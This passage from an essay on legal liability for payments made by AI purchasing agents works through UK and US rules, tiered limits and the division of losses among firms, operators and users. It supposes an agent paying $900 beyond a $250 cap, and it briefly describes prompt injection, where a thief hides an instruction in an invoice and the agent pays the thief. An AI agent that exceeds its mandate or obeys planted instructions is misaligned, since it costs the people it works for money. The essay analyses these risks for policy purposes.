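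Suppose the manager allows orders of up to $250 and the agent pays $900. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment firm normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence may lose the refund. Larger businesses can agree to weaker protection, but a workshop with six employees would probably count as a micro-enterprise and keep most of a consumer's rights.

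Who pays may depend on where the manager recorded the limit. If she registered it with the payment firm, the firm let through a payment she had not agreed to and would probably owe her a refund. If she only typed it into the agent's instructions, the firm received a properly signed request and did not know about the limit. It could argue that she had consented to whatever the agent sent.

A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons calls this a key problem, because a court would have to decide whether the agent exceeded its authority before deciding who was liable. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has pointed out that a principal is typically responsible for an agent that stays within its remit. A human buyer's remit may be set out in a contract, but an AI agent's could be spread across a signed mandate, a chat and a forgotten default setting.

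American rules are harsher on consumers. Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report a lost card within two business days. But under its official commentary, a consumer who gives another person access to an account is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond what they agreed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

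An AI agent is not a "person" under the regulation, but this may not help the consumer. If a court treated the agent as the consumer's tool, as the appeals court did with Perplexity's assistant, the payment would count as the consumer's own. If the court instead treated the operator as the person with access, the commentary would apply, and the consumer could still lose.

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Their bank transfers are covered by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted. A bank can usually hold a business to a payment if the two agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The bank must also have followed any written instructions from the business that restrict payments. A cap therefore has some legal force if the furniture maker has registered it with its bank, but probably none if it exists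 only in the agent's prompt.

### When an agent stays within its mandate but makes a mistake

If the agent spends $180 on 200 hinges when the furniture maker wanted 20, the payment is still within the $250 limit. British and American law would probably both treat it as authorised. The furniture maker can ask to return the hinges, but its payment firm doesn't owe it money just because the agent ordered too many.

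UK law has one possible exception. Customers can claim a refund within eight weeks if they hadn't approved the exact amount a seller took and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. Parliament probably had hotel bills and car hire in mind. A mandate for "up to $250" doesn't state an exact amount either, so a furniture maker that normally spends $18 on hinges might try to use the rule to recover a much larger payment. The payment firm could reply that someone who signs a $250 limit should expect payments of up to $250.

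A wrong account number is worse, because a British payment firm that followed the number is generally not liable if an agent invents a digit and sends $180 to a stranger. The firm must only make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Davidovic and Tourpe note that when an agent makes this kind of mistake, separating unauthorised use from a user's negligence is difficult under existing rules. It is hard to say what a careful user would have done, since checking every digit defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

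The furniture maker could try to recover its loss from the operator, if their contract allows it. Suing the developer would be difficult. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as 180 unwanted hinges. About 26 percent of UK adults trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and Mills found limited awareness that the formal routes to compensation won't apply.

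### When someone deceives an agent

In the earlier example, a thief sent the purchasing agent a forged message that its hinge supplier had changed banks, and the payment firm held the $950 payment until the manager could check it. Suppose the firm had no rule requiring that hold and the agent paid the thief.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have generally had to reimburse consumers, micro-enterprises and small charities that fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. There is no guidance on how to allocate losses from agent payments, so Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might treat these payments by analogy with the reimbursement rules.

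The analogy is weakest on fraud reimbursement, where the furniture maker most needs it. The reimbursement rules cover customers whom a fraudster has deceived. A manager who read the forged message and approved the payment fits that description, but if the agent paid without asking her, the payment firm could argue that the rules don't apply because no person was deceived. If that argument succeeded, a business whose manager carelessly approved a payment would be better protected than one whose well-tested agent made the same mistake. The rules also exclude consumers who were grossly negligent, and it is unclear whether leaving an agent to pay invoices unsupervised would count.

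Prompt injection makes the categories harder to apply. If a thief steals the agent's key and signs a payment, the payment is plainly unauthorised. But if the thief hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent follows it, the agent itself signs the payment, even though the thief chose the payee and the amount. A court could treat this as the thief's payment or the customer's.

American law draws a similar line. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief tricks a consumer into revealing a password and then uses it, but generally not if the thief persuades the consumer to send the money. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction resembles both cases. For a US business, its agreement with its bank matters more. A bank that ignored a written list of approved payees would have trouble making the furniture maker bear the $950 loss.

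These cases could involve a lot of money. Rathi cites an estimate that the UK lost almost £1.3 billion to payment fraud in the previous year, before many agents were paying invoices. Payment firms can reduce the losses by improving their fraud checks. Freshfields suggests giving those checks the user's original instruction, the agent's identity token and its payment history, so they can tell a fast but legitimate agent from an anomaly.

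### How liability shapes the tiers

A payment firm will set its tiers according to how much it could lose. Mills expects a firm that can't allocate liability for another company's agent to demand its own human confirmation at every step. Banks protect themselves in much the same way when they ask poor customers for more documents than the law requires.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a payment firm earns $4 a month in fees from each new Tier 2 agent, and one agent in fifty loses the full $1,000 monthly cap. The expected loss is $20 per agent each month. A firm that bears every loss would be $16 worse off for each agent it admits, so it would refuse them all. Halving the cap would still leave an expected loss of $10, which is more than the $4 fee. But if each agent saves its owner $30 of work a month, refusing the agents costs owners more than the $20 in expected losses.

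If the firm bears none of the losses, it earns its $4 however badly the agents behave. It would therefore admit a group in which one agent in five goes wrong, even though the expected loss is $200 per agent, far more than each agent is worth to its owner.

A partial share can correct both mistakes. If the firm bears 15 percent of the losses, it admits the better group, which costs it $3 per agent, and refuses the worse group, which costs it $30. The right share depends on real fees and loss rates, and a regulator that guessed badly could recreate either mistake.

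FATF has told banks that a risk-based approach is not a "zero failure" approach, because criminals may sometimes use a bank that has taken all reasonable measures. Regulators should apply the same standard to payment firms that admit AI agents. If a regulator treated every bad purchase by an agent as proof that the payment firm had broken the rules, the firm's safest policy would be to admit only large companies with long records, and a student who wrote her own agent would never get to make a first transaction.

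Liability should therefore depend partly on what the firm did, as Gelb proposes for money-laundering penalties. A firm that lets a payment exceed the tier's cap, or ignores a revocation it has received, should bear the whole loss, while one that applied every required control should bear only a limited share. Published tiers make this easier to judge, because the firm knows in advance which controls it needs and a court can check whether it used them.

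The furniture maker should bear most of the cost of mistakes within the limit it chose. It knows how many hinges it needs, and the risk of paying for 200 gives it a reason to set a limit of $25. The operator should pay if it replaces the agent's model without telling anyone and the new version causes the loss, since neither the furniture maker nor the payment firm could have known the test results were out of date. Small operators may not be able to cover a large claim, so a payment firm would probably ask them for insurance or a deposit before raising their agents' limits.
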